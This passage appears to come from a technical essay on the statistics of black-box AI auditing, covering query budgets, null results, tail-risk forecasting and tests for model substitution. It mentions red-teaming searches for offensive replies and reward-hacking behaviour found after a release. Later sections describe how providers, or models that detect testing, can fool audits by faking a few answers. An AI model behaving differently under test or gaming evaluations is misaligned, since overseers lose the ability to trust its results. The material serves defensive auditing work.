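| Tradition and study | Aim | Feedback used | Reported queries | Result and baseline | What the count omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurophysiology: Xiao and Kreiman | Strongest response from one artificial unit | Activation, without noise | 10,000 images | Activation of 72.42, against 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random photographs | Training the image generator on over a million photographs |
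| Red teaming: Lee and colleagues | Many varied offensive replies | Judge's score from −1 to 1 | 20,000 | 10.3% offensive replies, against 0.8% for random prompts | Writing a million candidate prompts, 20,000 judge calls |
| Classifier attacks: HopSkipJumpAttack | Smallest change that causes a wrong label | Label only | 5,000 per picture | Median distance of 2.30, against 31.95 for the Boundary Attack | The correct label for each picture |
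| Active learning: BAFA on GPT-4.1-mini | Gap between two groups, to within 0.02 | Target's scores | 340 | 1,748 queries for stratified sampling | About 50,000 labelled examples, hours of computing |

The queries served different purposes, so these figures don't show that active learning is the most efficient tradition. BAFA's 340 queries were used to measure one number. The 5,000 queries to the image classifier were used to find a small change to one picture, and the attacker has to start again for each new picture. Lee and colleagues used 20,000 queries to find about 2,000 offensive replies from a chatbot that was easy to provoke. The targets also differed in noise and in how often they failed.

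Improvements over a baseline are also hard to compare, because they depend on how good the baseline is. Lee and colleagues' search found 13 times as many failures as choosing prompts at random, but only 1.3 times as many as sending the most offensive ones.

Methods within one study can differ in how many queries their success rates leave out, too. Lee and colleagues also tested a language model trained on prompts that had already succeeded. On the Bloom prompts, 12% of its queries drew offensive replies, slightly more than the 10.3% for their basic search. But its training used the target's answers to the entire pool of a million prompts, so it needed 51 times as many queries in total.

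## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose the auditor uses all 3,000 queries on the retailer's chatbot and never gets a piece of dangerous advice. The chatbot may be safe. But its failures may be too rare for 3,000 queries to reveal, or they may lie in a part of the search space the method never reached, or outside the search space. How many of these explanations the auditor can rule out depends on how they chose the queries. An adaptive search that finds no failures usually supports a weaker claim than a random sample of the same size that finds none.

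### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of what matters that the queries have tested. Auditors measure it in three ways, which often give different results. Usage coverage is the share of real use that the test queries represent. Input coverage is the share tested of everything a customer could type, even if no one ever types it. Category coverage is the share of a list of hazards or behaviours that the auditor has tested at least once.

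Suppose that 1,000 stock questions make up 90% of what customers ask, and that a safety standard lists 50 household hazards. Three ways to spend 3,000 queries might then compare like this:

| Test set | Usage coverage | Input coverage | Category coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stock question three times | 90% | Poor | 10% |
| 60 prompts on each listed hazard | 1% | Poor | 100% |
| Random strings of 20 words | Almost 0% | Best of the three | Almost 0% |

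Measured as the share of possible messages tested, input coverage is always close to zero, since 3,000 messages are a tiny fraction of the $10^{80}$ possible ones. A more useful measure is the distance from an untested message to the nearest tested one. Random strings do best on this measure because they are spread out, but they are useless for most other purposes. A diversity archive with one cell per hazard gives full category coverage, but its usage coverage may be very small.

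Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the gap between category coverage and usage coverage at OpenAI. The company's standard tests include real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave, sorted by type of disallowed content. To represent ordinary use, the researchers took a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. The prompts from the standard tests predicted it in 54%, close to chance.

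An outside auditor has no such logs. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the predictions got worse but were still informative. WildChat would represent a general assistant's users much better than it would represent the retailer's customers with blocked drains, so the retailer's auditor would do better to ask for a sample of customers' questions.

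### The rule of three

Suppose the auditor drew all 3,000 questions at random from those that customers ask. If the chatbot fails at rate $p$, the chance of a clean run of $n$ queries is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The upper bound is therefore the rate at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

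Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean random queries | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

After a clean run of 3,000 queries, a service that handles a million requests a day could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the auditor needs three million clean queries, three times the service's daily traffic. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible. For a probability of $10^{-9}$, the auditor would need three billion clean queries under the rule of three.

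The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such audits would find nothing. It does not mean that this chatbot has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 1,000. That chance would also depend on what the auditor knew about the chatbot beforehand.

The bound also covers only the failures that the judge detects. If the judge detects 60% of dangerous answers, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600.

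A null result also holds only under the conditions of the test. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show one type of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release the rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than from unrepresentative prompts. Statistical bounds do not account for this kind of error, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

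For a fixed list of prompts, the auditor has to apply the rule to each prompt separately. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Running a list once and finding no harmful answers is therefore very weak evidence that the model never gives one to any prompt on that list.

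### Why the bound fails for an adaptive search

The rule of three relies on every query having the same chance $p$ of revealing a failure. In an adaptive search, the chance $r_t$ at step $t$ depends on where the search has gone, and the probability of a clean run is

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n).$$

Suppose the chatbot fails only on dosing questions, but an early answer about acid gets a high score and the search uses its whole budget on questions about acids. Every $r_t$ is zero, so the search finds no failures whether the chatbot fails on one dosing question in 200 or on all of them.

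A clean search can still be good evidence if the method usually finds failures that exist, which researchers can check by planting some. The agent that looked for a hidden goal planted by Anthropic's researchers found it in 13% of attempts. An auditor who starts out thinking it equally likely that such a goal exists or not, and whose agent then finds nothing, should lower the probability only from 50% to

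$$\frac{0.87}{0.87 + 1} \approx 47\%.$$

With the 42% success rate of many pooled agents, the probability would fall to 37%. With the 96% success rate of the AI auditor that looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models, it would fall to 4%. These estimates assume that the real failure is as easy to find as the planted ones, but planted flaws are often large and of a known kind.

The simplest way to also get an upper bound on the failure rate is to keep part of the query budget for a separate random sample. If the auditor uses 1,500 queries for the search and 1,500 for the sample, and the sample contains no failures, the upper bound is 1 in 500. The choice of search queries doesn't affect this bound.

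Importance weights allow the auditor to use every query for both purposes, but a clean run needs care. If no query fails, the weighted estimate is exactly zero however the auditor distributed the queries, and so is its estimated standard error. A valid bound comes from the largest possible weight. If every question's traffic share is at most $W$ times its sampling probability at every step, then each draw has at least a $p/W$ chance of revealing a failure, whatever the earlier answers were. After a clean run the bound is therefore

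$$p \le \frac{3W}{n}.$$

$W$ is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the auditor samples in proportion to traffic. So if the run finds no failures and the auditor assumes nothing about where failures are, no adaptive scheme gives a tighter bound than random sampling from traffic. A scheme that draws each question at random from traffic half the time, and otherwise uses questions the search selects, has a $W$ of at most 2, so the bound is 1 in 500, the same as with the split budget.

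### Bounds that stay valid whenever the auditor stops

Random sampling alone doesn't prevent misleading results if an auditor keeps checking them and extending the test. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a chatbot's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, using the usual 95% bound. About 3,000 queries with no failures would be enough. With one failure, the auditor would need about 4,700 queries, with two failures 6,300, and with three 7,800. If the auditor extends the test each time it falls short, up to 7,800 queries, a chatbot that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions raise this percentage even more.

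A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving a bound after each query, with a 95% probability that all the bounds are correct. The auditor can build one by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each answer will be safe, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is that high or higher, the gambler cannot expect to make money and, by Ville's inequality, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler does reach $20, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher and stop.

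The size of the bets determines how fast the money grows. A gambler who expects a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 multiplies the money by $0.9999/0.999 \approx 1.0009$ after a safe answer and by 0.1 after a failure. The table compares this betting test with one whose length the auditor fixes in advance.

| Failures seen | Queries needed, length fixed in advance | Queries needed, free to stop at any time |
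|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 5,900 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,400 |

When there are no failures, being able to stop at any time requires about 11% more queries. Zhou and colleagues provide anytime-valid guarantees of this type. On their own, these guarantees only make it safe to choose when to stop. The gambler's odds are valid only if each question is drawn at random from customers' questions, so an auditor who picks questions adaptively also needs to record the probability of choosing each one and weight the results accordingly.

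### Covering the input space

An absence claim about infinitely many inputs is possible if the auditor knows how quickly the score can change. Suppose each input is a point with $d$ features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, such as the amount of drain cleaner or the size of the room. Let $s(x)$ be the judge's danger score, and suppose it is known that

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where the distance is the largest difference in any one feature. The number $L$ is called a smoothness (or Lipschitz) constant. If $L = 10$, the score can rise by at most 1 within a distance of 0.1. Suppose a score of 7 counts as a failure. If every possible input lies within 0.1 of a tested one, and all the tested inputs score below 6, no failure exists anywhere.

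The number of test points needed is called the covering number. In one dimension, five points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough for a radius of 0.1. In $d$ dimensions, a grid needs $5^d$ points, and no other arrangement needs fewer.

| Dimensions | Points needed at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 256 | about $10^{179}$ |

A budget of 3,000 queries is enough for four dimensions, but ten dimensions take about 10 million queries. The smaller of Wang and Ponce's two image generators has 256 dimensions.

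An auditor needs fewer queries when the model's answers are safe by a wide margin. If an input scores below 4.5, no input within a distance of 0.25 can fail, and at that radius $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ points are enough to cover ten dimensions. An adaptive auditor can therefore start with widely spaced queries and add more only around those with high scores. In this setting, a search that finds no failures proves that none exist.

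But nobody knows $L$ for a chatbot. The steepest change seen so far is only a lower limit on it, and a trigger phrase can make the score jump between two messages that differ by one word. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, an open model, gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries. One paraphrase raised that to 19%. Because rewording a request can change the result this much even when the meaning stays the same, testing one wording guarantees very little about another.

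### Failure types nobody has seen yet

Auditors sometimes do find failures and want to know how many other types they have missed. Suppose 3,000 random customer questions draw 12 dangerous answers of six types. One type occurs five times, another three times, and the other four once each. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of types seen exactly once, $N_1$, to estimate the chance that the next question reveals a new type:

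$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{4}{3{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{750}.$$

This works because a question set aside at random from the 3,000 relates to the other 2,999 as a new question would. The chance that the set-aside question shows a failure type found in none of the others is exactly $N_1/n$, since only the four singletons do. If a new question does produce a failure, the chance that the failure is of a new type is about 4 in 12.

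The estimate gives the combined frequency of the unseen failure types but not their number, so there could be one type or a thousand very rare ones. The estimate depends on how finely the auditor divides failures into types. If the search has found no failures, $N_1$ and the estimate are both zero, so the auditor needs to use the rule of three instead.

Good–Turing assumes that the questions are independent random draws from one distribution. Adaptive search can break this assumption and push the estimate down or up. The reinforcement-learning method EMBER, for example, settled on one pattern of attack for each kind of failure. A thousand successes of a single type would give $N_1 = 0$, since no type was seen exactly once, and the estimate would imply that there was nothing left to discover. A diversity archive that keeps one prompt for each type would have the opposite effect. Every type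 would appear exactly once, so the estimate would imply that the next failure is certain to be new. Both estimates would be products of the search method and would not measure the target's undiscovered failures.

Somebody also has to recognise a new type of misbehaviour when it appears. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on the simulated conversations to look for misbehaviour that wasn't yet on their list. They found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. It is much easier to show that a behaviour is rarer than a stated rate than to show that it never occurs. By the rule of three, about 100,000 clean conversations are enough to support a limit of 0.003%, if the audit would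 recognise the behaviour.

### When the generator cannot produce the failure

A search can also find nothing because its generator never produces the right inputs. Wang and Ponce's 2026 comparison of a texture generator with an object generator is unusually clear evidence of this, because they ran both searches on the same recording site and alternated the pictures so that changes in the recording would affect both equally. Both searches used CMA-ES, with the step size adjusted to each generator. A search succeeded if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level. In V1, all ten texture searches succeeded and none of the ten object searches did. In V4, the texture generator succeeded almost twice as often as the object generator.

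A researcher with only the object generator might have concluded that nothing could drive these V1 sites harder. The object generator's first pictures drew stronger responses than the first textures did, so comparing the starting pictures would not have revealed the mistake. The textures overtook them within a few rounds. Two of the ten object searches in V1 pass a more lenient statistical test, but the difference between the generators is still large.

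In the inferotemporal cortex, the two generators succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 experiments, but not always in the same ones. By the more lenient test, both searches succeeded in 61 experiments and only one in another 25, so either generator alone would have missed some responsive sites. The generators differ in architecture, training and the features they represent, and Wang and Ponce did not isolate which of these differences explains the mismatch. They recommend using several generators.

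Prompt generators for language models can differ just as much. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often prompts from a fixed generator make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method, RareTrap, is an adaptive search that still produces a probability:

1. It draws 1,000 random lists of 200 numbers, turns each list into a prompt of 40 tokens and measures the length of the target's answer.
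2. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers becomes a threshold that one prompt in ten exceeds.
3. It makes small random changes to the 100 lists and accepts only those that keep the answer above the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again. The rule for proposing changes ensures that these prompts represent the generator's output above the threshold.
4. It repeats the last two steps with higher thresholds until enough answers reach the target length, then multiplies the shares together.

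For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the answers in the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching it was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. A plain random sample of that size would contain about one answer that long, too few for a useful estimate.

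RareTrap's generator uses a small language model to turn numbers into tokens. When Eshra and colleagues swapped that model for another, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the share of prompts that led to very long answers was 54.5% with one generator and 0.9% with the other. The figures differ because each describes a different set of prompts, not because either is wrong, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading either as an estimate of the rate in deployment. They checked the method against plain sampling in four set-ups and found close agreement, but did not validate it for much rarer events.

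An auditor who finds nothing should name the query generator in the report and, if the budget allows, repeat the search with a generator that works differently.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

All the bounds so far treat a safe answer as zero. Jones and colleagues instead measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure, using its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This can be one in a million for a prompt that looks safe in testing. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment.

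The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the upper tail follows a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They forecast the worst of $n$ prompts by reading off the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed.

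In terms of probabilities, a straight line means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the top 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
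|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The first two rows come from a test in which the auditor would almost certainly have seen no failures. The last row describes a prompt that fails for one user in 340.

The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level and of the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once. That chance can be high even if no prompt is particularly dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

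To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that Claude models would answer each prompt with a specific harmful sentence, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. On average the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders. The error shrank with larger samples, and when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

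These errors are large by most standards, but an auditor who has seen no failures often has no other estimate. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve.

Most outside auditors would struggle to use the method. The main experiments relied on the probability that the model assigns to a text chosen by the researchers, and few commercial interfaces provide this. Jones and colleagues also ran a version that estimates the probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, which takes at least a million queries. With 3,000 queries and 100 answers per prompt, an auditor could test 30 prompts and could not tell a probability of one in a million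 from zero.

### Later tests of the forecasts

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the forecast assumes that the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will turn out worst. If one customer question in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case, the line describes only the other questions, but a deployment with 100,000 questions will contain about ten of the dangerous kind.

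Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven open-weight models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to predict.

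This test was harsher than the original because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the sample and were hardly its extreme tail. In a separate analysis with 5,000 prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five measures, including the length and toxicity of replies. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these measures have a ceiling, which a straight line will overshoot. For offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. An auditor can't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error changes.

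Angell and colleagues got better results. They estimated the probability of any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence. To make this estimate, Angell's team altered a model's activations so that it misbehaved more often and then corrected for the alteration, which requires access to the weights. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict how bad the worst request among the other 70% would be, and the prediction was accurate. But they extrapolated to a set only 2.3 times as large. They also split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second group had close relatives in the first. The experiment therefore barely tests the second assumption, that the sample contains the kinds of prompts that turn out worst.

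Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can succeed if it sees only common inputs and the model's scores on those reveal little about the rare ones. They also prove that a test distribution and a deployment distribution can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. Their solution is to fine-tune the model until its tail fits the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, but fine-tuning requires access to the weights.

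## Models and providers that behave differently under test

Every result so far assumes that the auditor queries the same model that customers use. If $f$ answers the auditor and $g$ answers customers, the queries give evidence about $f$, and a claim about customers also requires $f = g$, which more queries to $f$ cannot establish. The assumption can fail because probing changes the model, the provider replaces it, the provider treats auditors differently from customers, or the model detects that it is being tested.

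### When probing changes the target

Sensory neurons respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated. DiMattina and Zhang point out that this is a problem for an adaptive search, which shows a series of nearly identical pictures as it approaches the best one. Suppose a rested neuron fires 50 spikes per second in response to picture A and 45 in response to picture B. After a series of pictures resembling A, the response to A might drop to 40, and the search would wrongly rank B higher.

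They therefore suggest replacing $f(x)$ with

$$f(x, h(t)),$$

where $h(t)$ is the history of stimuli and responses up to time $t$. The neuron may then have no single optimal stimulus, only a best one for a given history. Experimenters can mix in random pictures to reduce the effect, but this uses up recording time. They can also include adaptation in their model of the neuron. DiMattina and Zhang don't consider the problem fatal, since many searches have succeeded anyway and many neurons adapt very little.

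A chatbot's weights normally stay the same when someone asks it a question, but its answers depend on everything said earlier in the conversation and, if the service has a memory feature, on previous conversations. An auditor who sends 3,000 questions from one account with memory switched on may therefore not be running 3,000 independent tests. If early questions about bleach make the chatbot cautious for the rest of the audit, finding no failures is weak evidence of how it answers a new customer, and the rule of three no longer applies.

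The auditor, unlike a neurophysiologist, can usually reset the history by starting a new conversation with memory off. The auditor can also repeat a few fixed questions throughout the audit to check whether the answers drift anyway, as Ponce and colleagues did with their reference pictures. Some failures appear only late in a long conversation. For these failures, the history is part of the input, and the auditor should specify it in the claim.

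### Testing whether two services run the same model

Providers change models to save money, fix faults or add features, often without telling anyone. Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

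Resellers may also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, and found that 187 research papers had used them. They tested 24 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint results support the conclusion that a reseller has swapped the model but do not prove it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

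An auditor can treat the question as a statistical one and ask whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service, the test estimates

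$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

If the two models are the same, all three averages are equal and $D$ is zero. Suppose answers from the trusted copy match each other at 12 positions on average, answers from the service match each other at 14, and answers from different sources match at 10. Then $D = 12 + 14 - 20 = 6$. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool the answers, randomly reassign them to the two sources many times, and count how often $D$ is at least 6.

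The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 250 queries, about ten for each of 25 prompts, and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It almost always detected swaps between unrelated models, even in a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens, but its power was about 75% for closely related models in the Llama family. When the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, it flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

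### Partial swaps and honest differences

A provider who replaces only some of the answers is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the equality test had almost no power when the substitute model wrote a fifth of the answers. It also found that the test could raise false alarms, because honest providers may run the same model with different software.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer per prompt from the service with answers from a local copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The auditor ranks all the answers to a prompt by the probability the local copy assigns them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Too many of its answers near one end suggest that the service is running a different model.

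Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, concentrate on the differences between honest providers. These include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, penalties for repetition, and standing instructions. Such settings affect all the answers, whereas a partial swap produces a few that look odd while the rest look normal. The method runs the claimed model locally and scores how surprising each answer is:

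$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise that the model would produce at that point. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, which accounts for most of the honest variation. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the highest that simulated honest providers normally reach.

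The table gives the power when a substitute writes 10% of the answers.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | Previous release, from another provider | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous release, from another provider | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long answers | Previous release, from the developer | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
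| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | Smaller Gemma model | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With short answers and 200 requests, adapted versions of the two older tests had no power to detect 10% substitution once Mei and colleagues had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings. Their own method was tested on 26 ordinary endpoints and raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of the audits of each. The third row shows how much detection depends on luck. On long answers, the same older model was easy to detect when served by one provider and almost undetectable when served by another.

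The test also misses rare substitutions. It raises a flag only when at least six to nine of 200 answers are odd, depending on the model and the length of the answers. A provider who swaps the model on 1% of requests replaces only about two of those 200 answers.

### Watching for changes over time

Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which an outsider can run only if the weights are public. For a closed model, the auditor can compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to do this, using inputs for which the two most likely first output tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely token, but rounding errors make it alternate between tied ones. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

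The auditor finds such inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check takes only three answers per prompt, or 15 queries in all. If nothing has changed, three answers to a prompt with two equally likely answers will all be the same a quarter of the time. The chance of this on all five prompts is $(1/4)^5$, or about 1 in 1,000.

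Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one. An audit result can therefore go out of date within weeks. Their method finds a suitable input for about three quarters of endpoints. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so an alarm doesn't mean the change matters to customers, and the auditor would still have to repeat some of the safety tests.

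A provider can also keep the advertised model but tamper with how it generates answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied providers who secretly lengthen answers because they charge by the token. The auditor sends each question twice, the second time with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction lengthens an honest service's answers much more than those of a service that already pads them. The test needs no trusted copy of the model and no earlier answers for comparison. They found behaviour consistent with such manipulation at seven of 15 commercial services.

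### The bouncer problem

A provider might know that it is dealing with an auditor, or with someone who might complain. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers services that explain their decisions, such as a lender that tells applicants why it rejected them. It compares a provider in this position to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them that they have the wrong shoes.

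The lender can make its decision with a model that illegally uses age, then justify it with a second model, built to use only permitted information and reach the same decision about this applicant. The explanation fits the applicant's details and the decision, so a single query cannot expose the lie. Such a second model is easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no rules on the permitted information agree with any given decision.

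Two queries can expose a lender that gives false explanations for its decisions. If two applicants differ only in age and the lender accepts one and rejects the other, the decision must depend on age, whatever explanation the lender gives. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They searched for such pairs in 30 small neural networks trained on German credit data. Swapping four protected features at once changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

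They calculate that an auditor needs 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% sure of finding one. Treating the pairs as independent draws at the average rates gives lower figures, about 110 and 1,700. At two queries per pair, sex and marital status would require 5,110 queries by the first calculation or about 3,400 by the second, both over a budget of 3,000.

### How few answers a provider has to fake

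A provider that recognises the auditor can fake its model's decisions as well as the reasons it gives for them, so the auditor can't rely on the decisions it observes. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters, Meta kept track of the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform appear to have fewer scams than it did.

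Very few changes can be enough to pass a fairness test. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows a gap of 0.10 between the approval rates. The true gap is 0.11. Changing one decision moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the lender has to fake only two answers. In general, to bring a gap $d$ down to a tolerance $\epsilon$, it needs at least

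$$m \ge (d - \epsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

changes, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the test. If that group has only 40 members, one change will do.

Knowing the right answers helps the auditor only if the provider doesn't know what the auditor knows, so a public test set gives no protection against a dishonest provider. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditor's knowledge as a set of models that an honest provider might plausibly run. If the provider knows this set, it can answer the auditor's queries with a model from the set that also passes the fairness test, and so appear both fair and honest.

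An auditor with a private set of labelled examples can limit how many answers a provider fakes undetected. Suppose the auditor knows which of 400 applicants later repaid a loan. The lender's real model gets 40 of them wrong, and the auditor accepts up to 48 errors. If every faked answer turns a correct decision into an incorrect one, the lender can fake eight answers without being caught, enough to hide a gap of 0.04. A stricter limit would let the lender hide less, but it might also fail an honest lender whose model is inaccurate.

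### A model that changes after the audit

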